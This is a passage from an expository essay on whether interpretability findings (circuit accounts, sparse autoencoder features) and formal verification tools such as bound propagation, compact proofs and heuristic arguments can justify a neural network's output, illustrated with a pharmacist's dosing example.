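But an argument can only support an answer in this way if the reader can verify its premises and knows that nothing important is missing. Suppose one of the patient's other medicines slows the drug's removal by the liver, so that he needs a quarter of the dose. The pharmacist could confirm all three of the model's claims and still reach the wrong conclusion. New facts can overturn most reasoning about medicines, or about anything else in the world, although they can't invalidate a valid mathematical proof.

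A reader who cannot check whether the text leaves something out has to trust that it includes everything relevant. It then matters whether the text describes the real computation, because if an interaction with the liver influenced the network's answer, a faithful account would mention it, but an argument composed afterwards to support the answer might not. Readers therefore need to know more about where an argument came from when they can check less of it themselves.

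### Outputs that nobody can check in time

People cannot independently check many of the outputs they most want, at least when they need to act. Nobody can check a forecast of the sea level in 2100 against measurements until then. A doctor may be able to confirm what a scan shows only by performing an operation that the scan was meant to avoid. Even the outcome does not always show whether the output was right. If the pharmacist's patient takes half the dose and recovers, she cannot find out whether he would have recovered sooner on the full dose.

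In such cases she can still rely on computational reliabilism, if someone has tested the system on enough similar cases with known answers. Such testing is realistic for common combinations of medicines. But if only 40 people a year take her patient's combination, collecting 3,000 cases would take 75 years.

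## Whether recovered components are unique and faithful

The components that interpretability researchers recover from a network might support its answer about a combination of medicines too rare to test, but only if the network uses those components. A description of the network's components can fit everything researchers have observed and still be only one convenient choice among many. Three questions about such a description are easy to confuse.

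- *Uniqueness*: do incompatible descriptions fit equally well? To find out, researchers have to look for rivals.
- *Faithfulness*: does the description match the computation? The best evidence comes from changing a component and seeing whether the network responds as the description predicts.
- *Completeness*: how much does the description leave out? Researchers can run the network on the described parts alone, or try their method on artificial data whose features they know.

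A bus map can be faithful without being complete, and two quite different maps of the same routes can both be faithful.

### Many accounts of one small network

The *exclusive or* of two inputs a and b, each 0 or 1, is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. A network can compute it with two hidden units, u = ReLU(2a + 2b − 1) and v = ReLU(3 − 2a − 2b), and the output 3 − u − v.

| Inputs equal to 1 | u | v | Output |
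|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 3 | 0 | 0 |

A researcher could describe what each unit detects in two ways. She could say that u detects whether at least one input is 1, because u is above 0 only then, and that v detects whether both are 1, because v is 0 only then. Or she could say that u detects whether both inputs are 1, because u is above 2 only then, and that v detects whether at least one is 1, because v is above 2 only when neither is. In both accounts, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1 but not both. Both fit every row, but they differ on which unit does which job.

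Activation patching can decide whether u detects "at least one input is 1" or "both inputs are 1". When both inputs are 1, u is 3. The researcher replaces this 3 with 1, the value u has when only one input is 1. If u detects "at least one", both values mean the same thing, so the output should stay at 0. If u detects "both", the output should change to 1. The output is 3 − 1 − 0 = 2, which counts as 1 if the threshold is 0.5. So u detects "both", and this account also predicts the result of every other such replacement.

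Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found that interventions do not always narrow the possible explanations of a network to one. They trained a network to compute exclusive or, using two hidden layers of three units each so that it was small enough to test every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that still gave all the right answers after they deleted the rest of the network. Interpreting each circuit's units as logic gates, such as AND and OR, they found about 536 interpretations per circuit, or some 45,500 in all. They also started from two algorithms for exclusive or and searched the network for units that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps, testing each match by swapping in values from other inputs. They found 159 ways to map the algorithms onto the network that passed this test perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

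Wider networks had many more accounts. When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of algorithm placements rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one interpretation of its circuits. However, when Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute several logic gates at once, the number of accounts fell as they added gates, up to four. Language models are far larger than these networks but also perform far more tasks, so it is hard to extrapolate to them. A larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s had 3,209 working circuits in its final layers. Those layers have only 21 connections, so many of the circuits must overlap heavily.

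Some of these numbers are not very alarming, because a circuit for exclusive or has to get only four combinations of inputs right. But the 159 placements passed an intervention test, which is supposed to provide the best evidence of faithfulness. A researcher who had found just one of them might have reported it as the algorithm the network uses. Choosing the simplest account does not solve the problem, since simplicity did not single out one account in these experiments. Requiring an account to pass several different kinds of test helps more. The account of the network that adds round a circle had to fit the weights, the neurons' activity and the effects of removing frequencies, which makes it much harder for a rival account to fit.

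### Autoencoders with different starting points

A sparse autoencoder also starts from random numbers, which are set by a value called the seed. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that training was robust to the choice between two seeds. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, reached a different conclusion for newer kinds of autoencoder. They paired each feature in one autoencoder with its best match in another trained on the same data in the same order. They compared features by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for two features that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles, and counted a pair as shared if it scored at least 0.7.

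Separately trained autoencoders for the language model Llama 3 8B, each with about 131,000 features, shared only 30 per cent of them. Smaller autoencoders for Pythia 160M shared 42 per cent. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in each appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these features had clear, accurate descriptions, so a reader of the descriptions could not have told that the other autoencoders lacked them. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder is a useful way to divide up a network's activity, but that we should not treat its features as a complete list of those the network truly uses.

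In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2 to test which features recur across runs. About 52 per cent of the features were stable, meaning that they recurred in at least 95 per cent of the other runs. About 10 per cent were unstable, recurring in at most 5 per cent. Longer training reduced the unstable share to about 8 per cent, where it levelled off. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Paulo and Belrose, who used larger autoencoders and a stricter matching rule.

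The unstable features also mattered less. Removing stable features damaged GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, which were active less often. The unstable features more often responded to word fragments or punctuation, and the stable ones to phrases and broader meanings.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable features are not just noise. The unstable features from different runs cover much the same region of the layer's activity but divide it up differently. In the same way, one surveyor might describe a place as 3 kilometres east and 1 kilometre north of a town, while another describes it as 2.83 kilometres north-east and then 1.41 kilometres south-east. They agree about the location but share no axis. The researchers tested this explanation on artificial data with 100 features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders found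 the other 80 almost every time, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that the explanation is possible, though they do not claim that it accounts for every unstable feature in a real model.

So a justification should rest on stable features where possible. Otherwise, a claim about the whole region is safer than a claim about one feature in it. Researchers can also choose a more stable method. The standard autoencoder, with ReLU and a penalty on total activity, had almost no unstable features in this study, but it reproduced GPT-2's activity less accurately. Gerasimov and colleagues avoided this loss of accuracy by pooling the most stable features from several runs and briefly training a new autoencoder starting from them. An autoencoder's good performance does not guarantee that its features will reappear in another run, as *Diminishing Returns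 of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also concludes, so researchers have to test for stability separately.

### Features in networks that have learned nothing

Finding meaningful features in a trained network is less impressive if the same method also finds them in a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers and trained sparse autoencoders on the resulting networks. They then tested automatic descriptions of 100 features from each autoencoder, much as Bricken and colleagues had done. In many settings, the descriptions for random networks scored about as well as those for trained ones, especially in the larger models. For comparison, they fed a trained network fresh random numbers in place of each word, so that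 a repeated word was represented differently each time, and the scores fell almost to chance.

A likely reason is that even a random network turns each word into a distinctive pattern. An autoencoder can find a feature that is accurately described as "active on Tuesday" even though the network has learned nothing about days of the week. A good description therefore does not show that the network has learned to use the feature.

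Heap and colleagues do not claim that trained networks contain nothing more than random ones. They measured how many different words activated each feature. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, whereas in random networks they remained tied to one or a few. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their own experiment on a random GPT-2, the share of stable features fell sharply. Testing whether features are stable can therefore reveal a failure that we would miss if we only checked how well they can be described.

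Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. In one version, the features' patterns stayed at their random starting values, so the autoencoder could learn only when to use them. In another, each pattern could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. These restricted autoencoders did about as well as ordinary ones on standard tests. They scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90, and 0.73 for making precise edits to the model's behaviour, compared with 0.72. The editing score is more troubling, because a test that intervenes on the model should be harder to pass by accident.

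However, the version with a limit of 0.8 is less random than it sounds. It lets a pattern turn by up to 37 degrees, so one that started at right angles to a real feature could reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it, not far below the 0.7 that other researchers count as a match. And when a feature comes back in nearly all of 96 runs, the starting point of any one run cannot have influenced it much. Korznikov and colleagues give good reason not to trust features because of their scores on these tests, but they do not undermine the evidence from stability.

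### What a decomposition leaves out

Nobody has a full list of the features a language model uses, so it is hard to say what share of them an autoencoder has found. Korznikov and colleagues therefore tested autoencoders on artificial data whose features they knew. The data represented 3,200 features in the activity of 100 units, with about 20 features active at a time. The most common features were active in about 6 per cent of cases and the rarest in about three in a million. Four kinds of autoencoder each reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation in the data, but three found only 7 to 9 per cent of the features and the fourth found 43 per cent. Nearly all the features they found were among the most common.

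An autoencoder can miss a rare feature because training minimizes its average error. Suppose a feature in the pharmacist's model represents a dangerous combination of medicines and is active on one record in 100,000. Missing this feature would barely raise the autoencoder's average error, but the feature might determine the recommendation for her patient. A random sample of test records would probably miss such cases too, so the evidence from components and the evidence from testing can both fail for the same patient.

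To assess one recommendation, she needs to know what influenced it, not every feature in the model. For a single prompt, researchers can check how much the output depends on the corrections in an attribution graph, which stand in for whatever the features miss. Méloux and colleagues draw a similar standard from the theory of causal abstraction, which says that anyone who leaves a part out of an explanation must justify the omission by showing that the part lacks causal influence. A graph that meets this standard is complete enough for its prompt, even if the autoencoder or transcoder behind it has missed most of the model's rare features. But Anthropic's researchers found most of the graphs they tried unsatisfying, so she may well not get one that meets the standard.

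### Two models that agree on every input

Even a perfect account of a network might not explain the phenomenon it predicts. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, consider scientists who train an accurate network, find out how it makes its predictions and conclude that the phenomenon works the same way. They work through three cases to argue that this conclusion does not follow, however accurate the network and however faithful the explanation.

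The easiest case is a network that relies on a shortcut. Networks trained to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays relied partly on the markers that label left and right, because the positive and negative images came from different sources. The networks' performance fell by about half at new hospitals. The explanations faithfully showed that the networks used the markers, but recognizing this as a mistake required medical knowledge.

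The next case is harder because an irrelevant feature, which might be how patients are positioned for an X-ray, predicts the diagnosis in every testable population. A network that uses positioning and one that uses signs of the disease would then have identical test records, however many patients the scientists collected. To tell the networks apart, someone would have to create a case where positioning doesn't predict the diagnosis, such as a ward where staff position every patient the same way. Knowing which case to create requires some knowledge of the phenomenon.

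In the last case nothing misleads the network, and its output is correct for every possible input. The cooling body illustrates why the conclusion still fails. One program multiplies the difference between the body's temperature and the room's by e^(−0.1), or about 0.905, once for each minute. Another evaluates the formula 20 + 70e^(−0.1t) once. They agree at every whole minute, and both give 45.75 degrees after ten. The first program's intermediate values are temperatures the body really passes through, but the second has no intermediate temperatures. A scientist who had only the formula program, and a perfectly faithful account of it, would be wrong to think that the body reaches its final temperature in one step. Both programs are accurate, and she could have a faithful account of each, so she cannot use accuracy or faithfulness to determine which one resembles the body.

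Oh and Jin apply the argument to circuits as well as to simpler explanations. They also consider designing a network so that its parts must match the known causes of a phenomenon. A faithful account of such a network could describe the phenomenon correctly, but only because the designers built that knowledge into it.

Oh and Jin's argument limits our understanding of the phenomenon, but not our justification for believing the output. They accept that a record of accurate predictions can justify someone in believing a prediction without knowing why it is right, and anyone who wants the body's temperature can use either program. Their argument also does little to weaken component justification, which uses knowledge of the world to judge the network rather than using the network to learn about the world. For example, the doctor who checks whether a patient's signs point to pre-eclampsia already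 knows what pre-eclampsia is.

### Consistency as a test

Researchers have no list of true components to compare an explanation with, but they could at least require explanations to be consistent. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) proposes two criteria for this.

- *Explanation method robustness*: one method gives similar explanations for similar networks or cases, and different explanations for different ones.
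- *Explanatory robustness*: different methods with the same goal give the same explanation of the same network or case, and different explanations of different ones.

They want researchers to establish that each method is robust before comparing methods, because unreliable methods might agree by chance. Both criteria require explanations to differ in some cases and be similar in others, since a method that gave the same explanation for everything would be consistent but useless. Some methods that highlight the important parts of an image come close to this, producing very similar pictures for trained and untrained networks. In some studies, LIME and SHAP, two popular methods for estimating how much each part of an input contributed to the output, rarely agree with each other.

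Schuster and Boge mostly discuss methods of this kind, but their criteria can also be applied to sparse autoencoders. The stable features in GPT-2 do well on explanation method robustness because they return in nearly every run and very few features remain stable when the network is random. The unstable features are harder to judge because the result depends on how we compare them. The runs give different explanations of the same network if we compare these features one by one, but the explanations largely agree if we compare the regions the features cover. Schuster and Boge leave the measure of similarity to the context, so their criteria do not determine which comparison is right.

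They consider the criteria necessary but not sufficient. All 96 autoencoders were built on the assumption that good descriptions have few active features, so if that is wrong for some part of GPT-2, their results could all be wrong there in the same way. Agreement with a method that does not share the assumption would be stronger evidence.

### When one faithful decomposition is enough

A defender can reply that component justification doesn't require a unique decomposition, just as either of two valid proofs is enough to establish a theorem. Williams and colleagues also reject the search for the "One True Decomposition". They discuss *feature splitting*, in which how broad or narrow an autoencoder's features are depends on choices the researchers make. This is a problem only if one set of features has to be the right one. Biologists can describe a neuron as firing or describe the ion channels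 that open and close when it fires, and neither description is the only correct one. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

This is a good reply when the decompositions are compatible. A feature for antibiotics and three narrower features for particular antibiotics can both describe a network accurately, as can two sets of axes for the same region. But many of the accounts that Méloux and colleagues found are incompatible, since they differ on which algorithm the network uses or where a step takes place. We can know that two different proofs are both valid, but if two incompatible accounts pass all the same tests, we do not yet know that either is faithful.

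How much this matters depends on how the pharmacist wants to use the account. Suppose that on one account, her model multiplies a patient's weight in kilograms by 6 to get the dose in milligrams. On a rival account, it also caps the dose at 540 milligrams, the dose for the heaviest patient in the training data, who weighed 90 kilograms. For a patient who weighs 80 kilograms, she does not have to choose between the accounts, because both give 480 milligrams, which she can check against the handbook. For a patient who weighs 95 kilograms, they give 570 and 540, so she needs to know which is true. This is a problem for component justification, because recovered components were supposed to help with unfamiliar patients like this one.

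Researchers can often settle such a disagreement without knowing the right dose, because they only have to compare the account with the network. They can enter a made-up patient who weighs 95 kilograms and see whether the component produces 570 or 540. They can repeat this for thousands of other made-up patients without asking pharmacologists for the correct doses. One decomposition is enough if it correctly predicts what the component does across the range where she wants to rely on it, and if whatever it leaves out has little effect on the output there. Other accounts may pass the same tests, but that isn't a problem for her if they agree about the dose throughout that range.

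The tests cover only the kinds of patient that someone thinks to make up. If the model does not apply its rule to patients on dialysis, and no test includes one, every account that has passed so far may be wrong about those patients.

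## Whether correct components make correct outputs

Suppose researchers have found every component that affects the model's recommendation to the pharmacist, and each one works correctly. One component halves the dose for patients with poor kidney function. Another halves it for patients who take a medicine that slows the drug's removal by the liver. Her patient has both problems, and the standard dose is 480 milligrams. A pharmacologist would approve of both components, but the recommendation also depends on how the model combines them. It will recommend 120 milligrams if it applies one reduction after the other, but no drug at all if it adds the two 50% reductions together.

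So a network's output can be wrong even if every component is correct. The composition rule for the cooling body came partly from a theorem about Euler's method that was proved before anyone ran the program. A trained network comes with no such theorem, so researchers have to find another basis for a composition rule.

### How errors grow from layer to layer

Real components are only approximately correct, so a composition rule also has to tell us what happens to their errors. Suppose a network has 12 layers and our description of each is off by at most 0.001. Each layer also passes on the error it receives, and may enlarge it. If a layer can at most double an incoming error, the total is at most 0.001 after the first layer, 0.003 after the second, and after the twelfth

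0.001 × (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2¹¹) = 0.001 × 4,095 ≈ 4.1.

If each layer instead multiplies the incoming error by at most 0.9, the total is at most

0.001 × (1 − 0.9¹²) / (1 − 0.9) ≈ 0.007.

The descriptions of the individual layers are equally accurate in both cases, but one limit is about 570 times the other. If the network's score for "half the dose" is 5 points above its score for "the full dose", errors of 0.007 in each score cannot change the recommendation, but errors of 4.1 can, because together they could close a gap of up to 8.2 points.

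The cooling body is a favourable case because the analyst can calculate from the equation how errors will change. With one-minute steps, Euler's method multiplies any error in the temperature by exactly 0.9 at each step. The error shrinks because a body that the program makes too warm also cools too fast. Nobody chooses the corresponding factors for a network, but engineers can calculate an upper limit for each layer from its weights. These limits are often higher than the actual growth, since an error grows by the full factor only if it lies in the direction that the layer stretches most.

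### When each component is usually right

Some components are better judged by how often they are right than by how far off they are. Suppose the output depends on 100 such components, each right for 99 per cent of patients. The share of patients for whom all 100 are right depends on how much the components' failures overlap.

| Relation between the failures | All 100 components right |
|---|---|
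| Every component fails on the same patients | 99% of patients |
| The failures are independent | 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37% |
| No two components fail on the same patient | 0% |

The chance that at least one component fails is no greater than the sum of the components' separate chances of failing. This limit, called the *union bound*, is all we can use if we do not know how the failures are related. Here the sum is 100 × 1 per cent, or 100 per cent, so the bound guarantees nothing. To guarantee that all the components are right for 99 per cent of patients, each would have to be right for 99.99 per cent. The guarantee is stronger when the output depends on fewer components. With ten components, each right for 99 per cent of patients, all ten are guaranteed to be right for at least 90 per cent.

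Independence would be hard to defend for a network, because training adjusts all the weights together. The output may also be right when some components are wrong, since their errors can cancel, as holists say happens in climate models. In that case, correcting one component could make the output worse.

### Bound propagation

*Formal verification* avoids guesses about how errors combine. A verification tool calculates with the network's actual weights and tries to prove that a stated property holds for every input in a certain range. The basic technique, *bound propagation*, works out the range of values that each layer can produce. The network for exclusive or with two hidden units is small enough to do by hand:

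u = ReLU(2a + 2b − 1), v = ReLU(3 − 2a − 2b), output = 3 − u − v.

Suppose the inputs are noisy. The input a should be 0 but may be as high as 0.1, and b should be 1 but may be as low as 0.9. We want to prove that the output is always above 0.5, so that it counts as a 1.

1. 2a + 2b lies between 1.8 and 2.2.
2. So u lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and so does v.
3. So u + v lies between 1.6 and 2.4, and the output lies between 0.6 and 1.4.

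These three lines cover infinitely many inputs. The composition rule is that each range contains every value the network could produce from the range before it, so the last range contains every possible output. This holds for any number of layers, whatever the units stand for. A researcher needed a patching experiment to find out whether u detects "at least one input is 1" or "both inputs are 1", but the proof is the same either way.

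The ranges can be too wide to be useful. If the noise is up to 0.2, then u and v each lie between 0.6 and 1.4, and the calculation shows only that the output lies between 0.2 and 1.8, which isn't enough to tell whether it is above a threshold of 0.5. The output is actually 1 for all these inputs, because v falls by as much as u rises. The calculated range is too wide because it allows for impossible combinations, such as u and v both being 1.4.

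*Linear bound propagation* solves this problem by carrying formulas forward instead of ranges. Both units are active throughout this range, so u is 2a + 2b − 1, v is 3 − 2a − 2b, and their sum is always 2. If a unit is active for only some inputs, the method bounds ReLU between straight lines. For example, if ReLU's input z lies between −0.2 and 1.8, then ReLU(z) is never below z and never above 0.9(z + 0.2).

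*Branch and bound* divides the inputs into smaller regions and analyzes each one separately. Halving the ranges of a and b gives four regions, and the simple method puts the output between 0.6 and 1.4 in each. Tools can also split a problem according to whether a unit is active. In the worst case, each unit split this way doubles the number of cases, as each branch does in an ordinary program.

A tool can also find that a property is false. For example, if a and b are both meant to be 1 but may be as low as 0.8, the output should stay below 0.5, but at a = b = 0.8 it is 0.8. Whether this is a fault depends on how much noise the network is supposed to tolerate. That can't be determined from the weights or the definition of exclusive or, so people have to state the property. They don't need to state a standard for any weight, so the argument that learned parameters have no specified meaning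 does not count against verification. Verification takes what the components calculate as given and derives what the output must be, without justifying the components themselves.

### What tools can verify

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 tools on the same problems. The main track had 3,373 problems about 467 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound, settled 3,164 of the problems, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Many of the problems were easy, though, since a deliberately simple baseline tool entered by one of the organisers settled 1,551.

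The networks in the competition ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The largest was an image classifier, and some of the 18 problems about it allowed only a single pixel to change. Vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, are hard to verify, so one set of problems about them used two small networks, with two and three layers and no more than 76,000 parameters. A network's inclusion in the competition doesn't mean that any tool solved all the problems about it.

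Any tool is likely to have difficulty as networks grow. One set of problems encodes logic puzzles as networks, so a tool that could quickly settle every problem of this kind could also quickly solve every such puzzle. Most computer scientists believe no program can do that.

Another set of problems uses six image classifiers that engineers trained to be easier to verify. α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 images per network. It could not decide 5 per cent of the 60,000 problems, or 14 per cent of those for the worst network. Training for such guarantees also seems to make networks less accurate. In the table, "proven" means that the network classifies the image correctly and has been proved to keep doing so when every colour value changes by up to the given amount, on a scale from 0 to 255.

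| CIFAR-10 network | Largest change | Correct | Proven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 2 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| Wider | 2 | 85.4% | 60.3% |
| Standard width | 8 | 57.2% | 35.5% |

The wider network classified more images correctly than the standard one, but the tool could prove less about it.

The properties may be a more serious limit than the sizes. Most of the problems concern *local robustness*, meaning that small changes to an input do not change the answer. A wrong answer can also be robust. If the hospitals' network misses a dangerous combination of medicines, knowing that it would also miss the combination in a slightly heavier patient doesn't help the pharmacist.

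Engineers can state more useful properties when the inputs and outputs have a clear meaning. One set of networks advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has five inputs that describe the state of the aircraft, and its designers wrote ten rules that its advice should obey. In other problems, engineers check whether a prediction rises when it should, or whether a network's plan for a power grid keeps the lines within their limits.

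Language is harder. Ladner and colleagues include a small network that sorts sentences into two classes and could screen what people ask a medical chatbot. A larger language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. Each sentence was rephrased in many ways, and a box was drawn around the resulting lists. The tools then try to prove that the network puts every point in the box into the right class. Nobody has proved that the next person's phrasing will fall inside the box, because that depends on the language model, which the tools do not verify.

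When nobody can write a property as a formula, another network can serve in place of the formula. In one problem, a network draws a picture of a vehicle at a given distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The tools try to prove that the two distances nearly agree. A proof is a reason to believe the picture is right only if the second network is reliable, and someone would have to justify that in some other way.

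The verification tool is itself a component that can fail. Many tools don't account for rounding in computer arithmetic, so a verdict very close to the boundary can depend on the machine. The organisers recorded wrong results or missing counterexamples for eight of the 13 tools, ranging from one case for α,β-CROWN to 955 for a new tool whose author partly blamed a late bug. They recorded none for the runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers created mostly with the language model Claude Opus 4.8. In the longer term, the organisers want every tool to supply a proof when it reports that a property is verified. Another program could then check the proof, as Lean's kernel does for theorems, so nobody would have to trust the tool.

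### Compact proofs

Verification tools make little use of what interpretability researchers discover. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether understanding a network's mechanism could shorten a proof about it. They trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random start, to pick out the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The networks were right 99.92 per cent of the time on average, which the researchers could check by running all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

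The networks have a single layer, which pays more attention to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is 1 smaller. If the inputs are 50, 49 and two much smaller numbers, the 50 gets about 77 per cent of the attention. Even if the other three numbers are all 49, it still gets 53 per cent.

This mechanism makes it possible to treat many inputs together. For example, the researchers proved that if a network of this form is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on inputs that mix them. Faster proofs group together all the numbers well below the largest and assume the worst about them. Gross and colleagues devised 102 proof strategies, and these four show the trade-off:

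| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also group the smaller numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without a trick for adding up worst cases | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second proof takes about four million times less arithmetic than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The trick in the last row reduces the kind of loss that made the ranges for u and v too wide. Suppose y is either 0 or 10, and we need the smallest possible value of y + (5 − y). The sum is always 5, but taking the worst case of each part separately gives 0 + (−5) = −5, because it uses y = 0 in the first part and y = 10 in the second. Gross and colleagues reduced this loss by moving the terms that depend on y into one part before taking the worst case.

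Unlike the other ways of using an interpretation, a compact proof gives a guarantee that holds even if the interpretation is mistaken. For any network with this layout, the proof calculates a lower bound on that network's accuracy. A mistaken interpretation can make this bound weak, but not false. The researchers found some evidence that the bounds are tighter for networks that fit the interpretation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) accordingly treats compact proofs as a way of assessing any mechanistic explanation, however researchers arrived at it. Compact proofs also make it less of a worry that many incompatible accounts can fit one network. If two accounts both lead to a proof, both guarantees hold, and we can use the stronger one.

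The main obstacle was small errors that nobody could explain. The attention that each number gets depends on a table of scores, which is the product of several smaller tables. One simple pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next, accounts for almost all of the score table, and replacing the whole table with that pattern does little harm. But to shorten the proof further, Gross and colleagues replaced each of the smaller tables with a simple pattern and assumed that the leftover errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, too large for the proof to guarantee anything.

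The worst-case error is so much larger than the typical error because independent errors tend to cancel. A hundred errors of 0.01 with random signs typically add up to about 0.1, but they could add up to 1, and a proof has to allow for that unless it includes a reason to rule it out. Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short reason exists. If so, the problem will probably get worse in networks larger than theirs, which had only one layer.

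### A proof about one component

The networks that pick the largest number have no ReLU units. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied ReLU units in a network that computes the remainder when a + b is divided by 59, which is closely related to the network that adds round a circle. Other researchers had described what enters and leaves its 512 hidden units, but had confirmed what the units compute in between only by running all the inputs.

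Yip and colleagues found that the hidden units approximate the area under a curve. Each unit contributes a rectangle, whose height depends on the inputs and whose width depends on the unit's weights. With infinitely many units, evenly spread, the rectangles would add up to

∫ ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)),

where φ runs from −π to π, c is a possible answer and w is 2πk/59 for some whole number k. The right-hand side is largest when c is the right answer.

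The units do something similar to Euler's method, so Yip and colleagues could bound the error in a similar way. The curve's slope never exceeds 2, which limits how far it can stray from the top of each rectangle. For the four values of k that the main network uses, the proven limits were 48 to 70 per cent of the average size of the integral, while the real errors were 3 to 5 per cent. The proof assumes that all the rectangles err in the same direction, but some are too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancel. The researchers say they do not know how to calculate this cancellation efficiently.

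In 100 of the 151 trained networks, every unit had the same main frequency in its inputs as in its outputs. For these 100, the rectangles approximated the integral closely in 82 per cent of the cases examined, with a median proven limit of 40 per cent.

The limit holds for every pair of inputs, and the time to compute it grows only linearly with the number of weights. But it covers only how far one component departs from its specification. To prove the network's answer correct, someone would also have to add the limits for the different values of k, include the smaller terms the formula omits, and show that the right answer still has the highest score. Limits of 48 to 70 per cent would make this difficult.

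### Heuristic arguments

A proof has to allow for every way errors could combine, including very unlikely ones. In 2022, Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu suggested using *heuristic arguments* where proofs are infeasible. A heuristic argument treats quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection. For the 100 components that are each right for 99 per cent of patients, the initial estimate would be that all 100 are right for 37 per cent of patients. If somebody noticed that most of the components fail on the same patients, the estimate would go up. Unlike a valid proof, a heuristic estimate is *defeasible*, meaning that new information can overturn it.

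At the Alignment Research Center, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) apply this approach in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They estimate a network's average output without running it on any inputs. Like bound propagation, their method goes through the network layer by layer, but it tracks how each unit's values are distributed rather than the range they could fall in.

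In a small example, x and y are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Two units compute u = ReLU(x) and v = ReLU(y), and a third computes ReLU(u − v).

1. The averages of u and v are both 0.80, and their variances are both 1.36.
2. The average of u − v is therefore 0. Its variance is 2.73, since u and v are independent.
3. If u − v followed a bell curve, the average of ReLU(u − v) would be 0.66.

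The correct average is 0.56. The estimate is too high because u − v is exactly zero a quarter of the time and so does not follow a bell curve. More elaborate versions of the method also track how the units vary together, along with further quantities called *cumulants* that measure departures from a bell curve. The method works better in a wide network because each unit usually adds up many contributions, which brings its distribution closer to a bell curve.

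Wu and colleagues tested the method on networks with random weights and four hidden layers of 256 units. Across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, it beat the usual method of running random inputs and averaging the results, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage grew as the outputs became rarer. This is promising because ordinary testing needs far too many cases to rule out rare but dangerous recommendations.

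The method is still far from applying to the pharmacist's model. The main results concern untrained networks. Training creates connections between the weights, and a heuristic argument goes wrong when it misses one. The theorems limit the error only on average over random weights, so they guarantee nothing about any particular network. The method also needs a mathematical description of the inputs, which Wu and colleagues expect to have for board games or formal mathematics but which nobody has for patients.

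### One output or an average

The pharmacist wants to know about one patient, but some of these methods establish only something about many inputs taken together.

| Work | What it establishes | Does it justify a single output? |
|---|---|---|
| Tools in Ladner and colleagues | A stated property of every output in a range of inputs | Yes, as far as the property goes |
| Gross and colleagues | A minimum average accuracy | Only for inputs that the proof covers individually |
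| Yip and colleagues | A maximum error for one component, on every input | No, without a further composition rule |
| Wu and colleagues | An estimate of the average output | No |

A proof that a property holds for every input in a range applies to each input in that range. If a tool proved that the hospitals' network always calls for a lower dose when kidney function is below 30 per cent of normal, the pharmacist could apply this to any such patient, however common such patients were and however the hospitals had chosen their test records. A generalisation bound or a test can't give this assurance about each patient, because both limit only the rate of error.

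An average error can limit how many outputs are badly wrong, but it doesn't show which ones. If a network's doses are off by 2 milligrams on average, at most one patient in ten can receive a dose that is off by 20 milligrams or more, but the pharmacist's patient might be among them. Similarly, a guaranteed accuracy of 95.3 per cent on 16.8 million inputs allows about 790,000 mistakes. A reliabilist can still count the pharmacist's belief as justified if the error rate is low enough for what is at stake.

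The proofs by Gross and colleagues contain more information than the averages they establish. They reach the 95.3 per cent by counting inputs on which the network must be right, so someone with a particular input can check whether the proof guarantees a correct output for it. A similar proof about a medical network would be more useful to the pharmacist than the average alone, because she could check whether it covered her patient.

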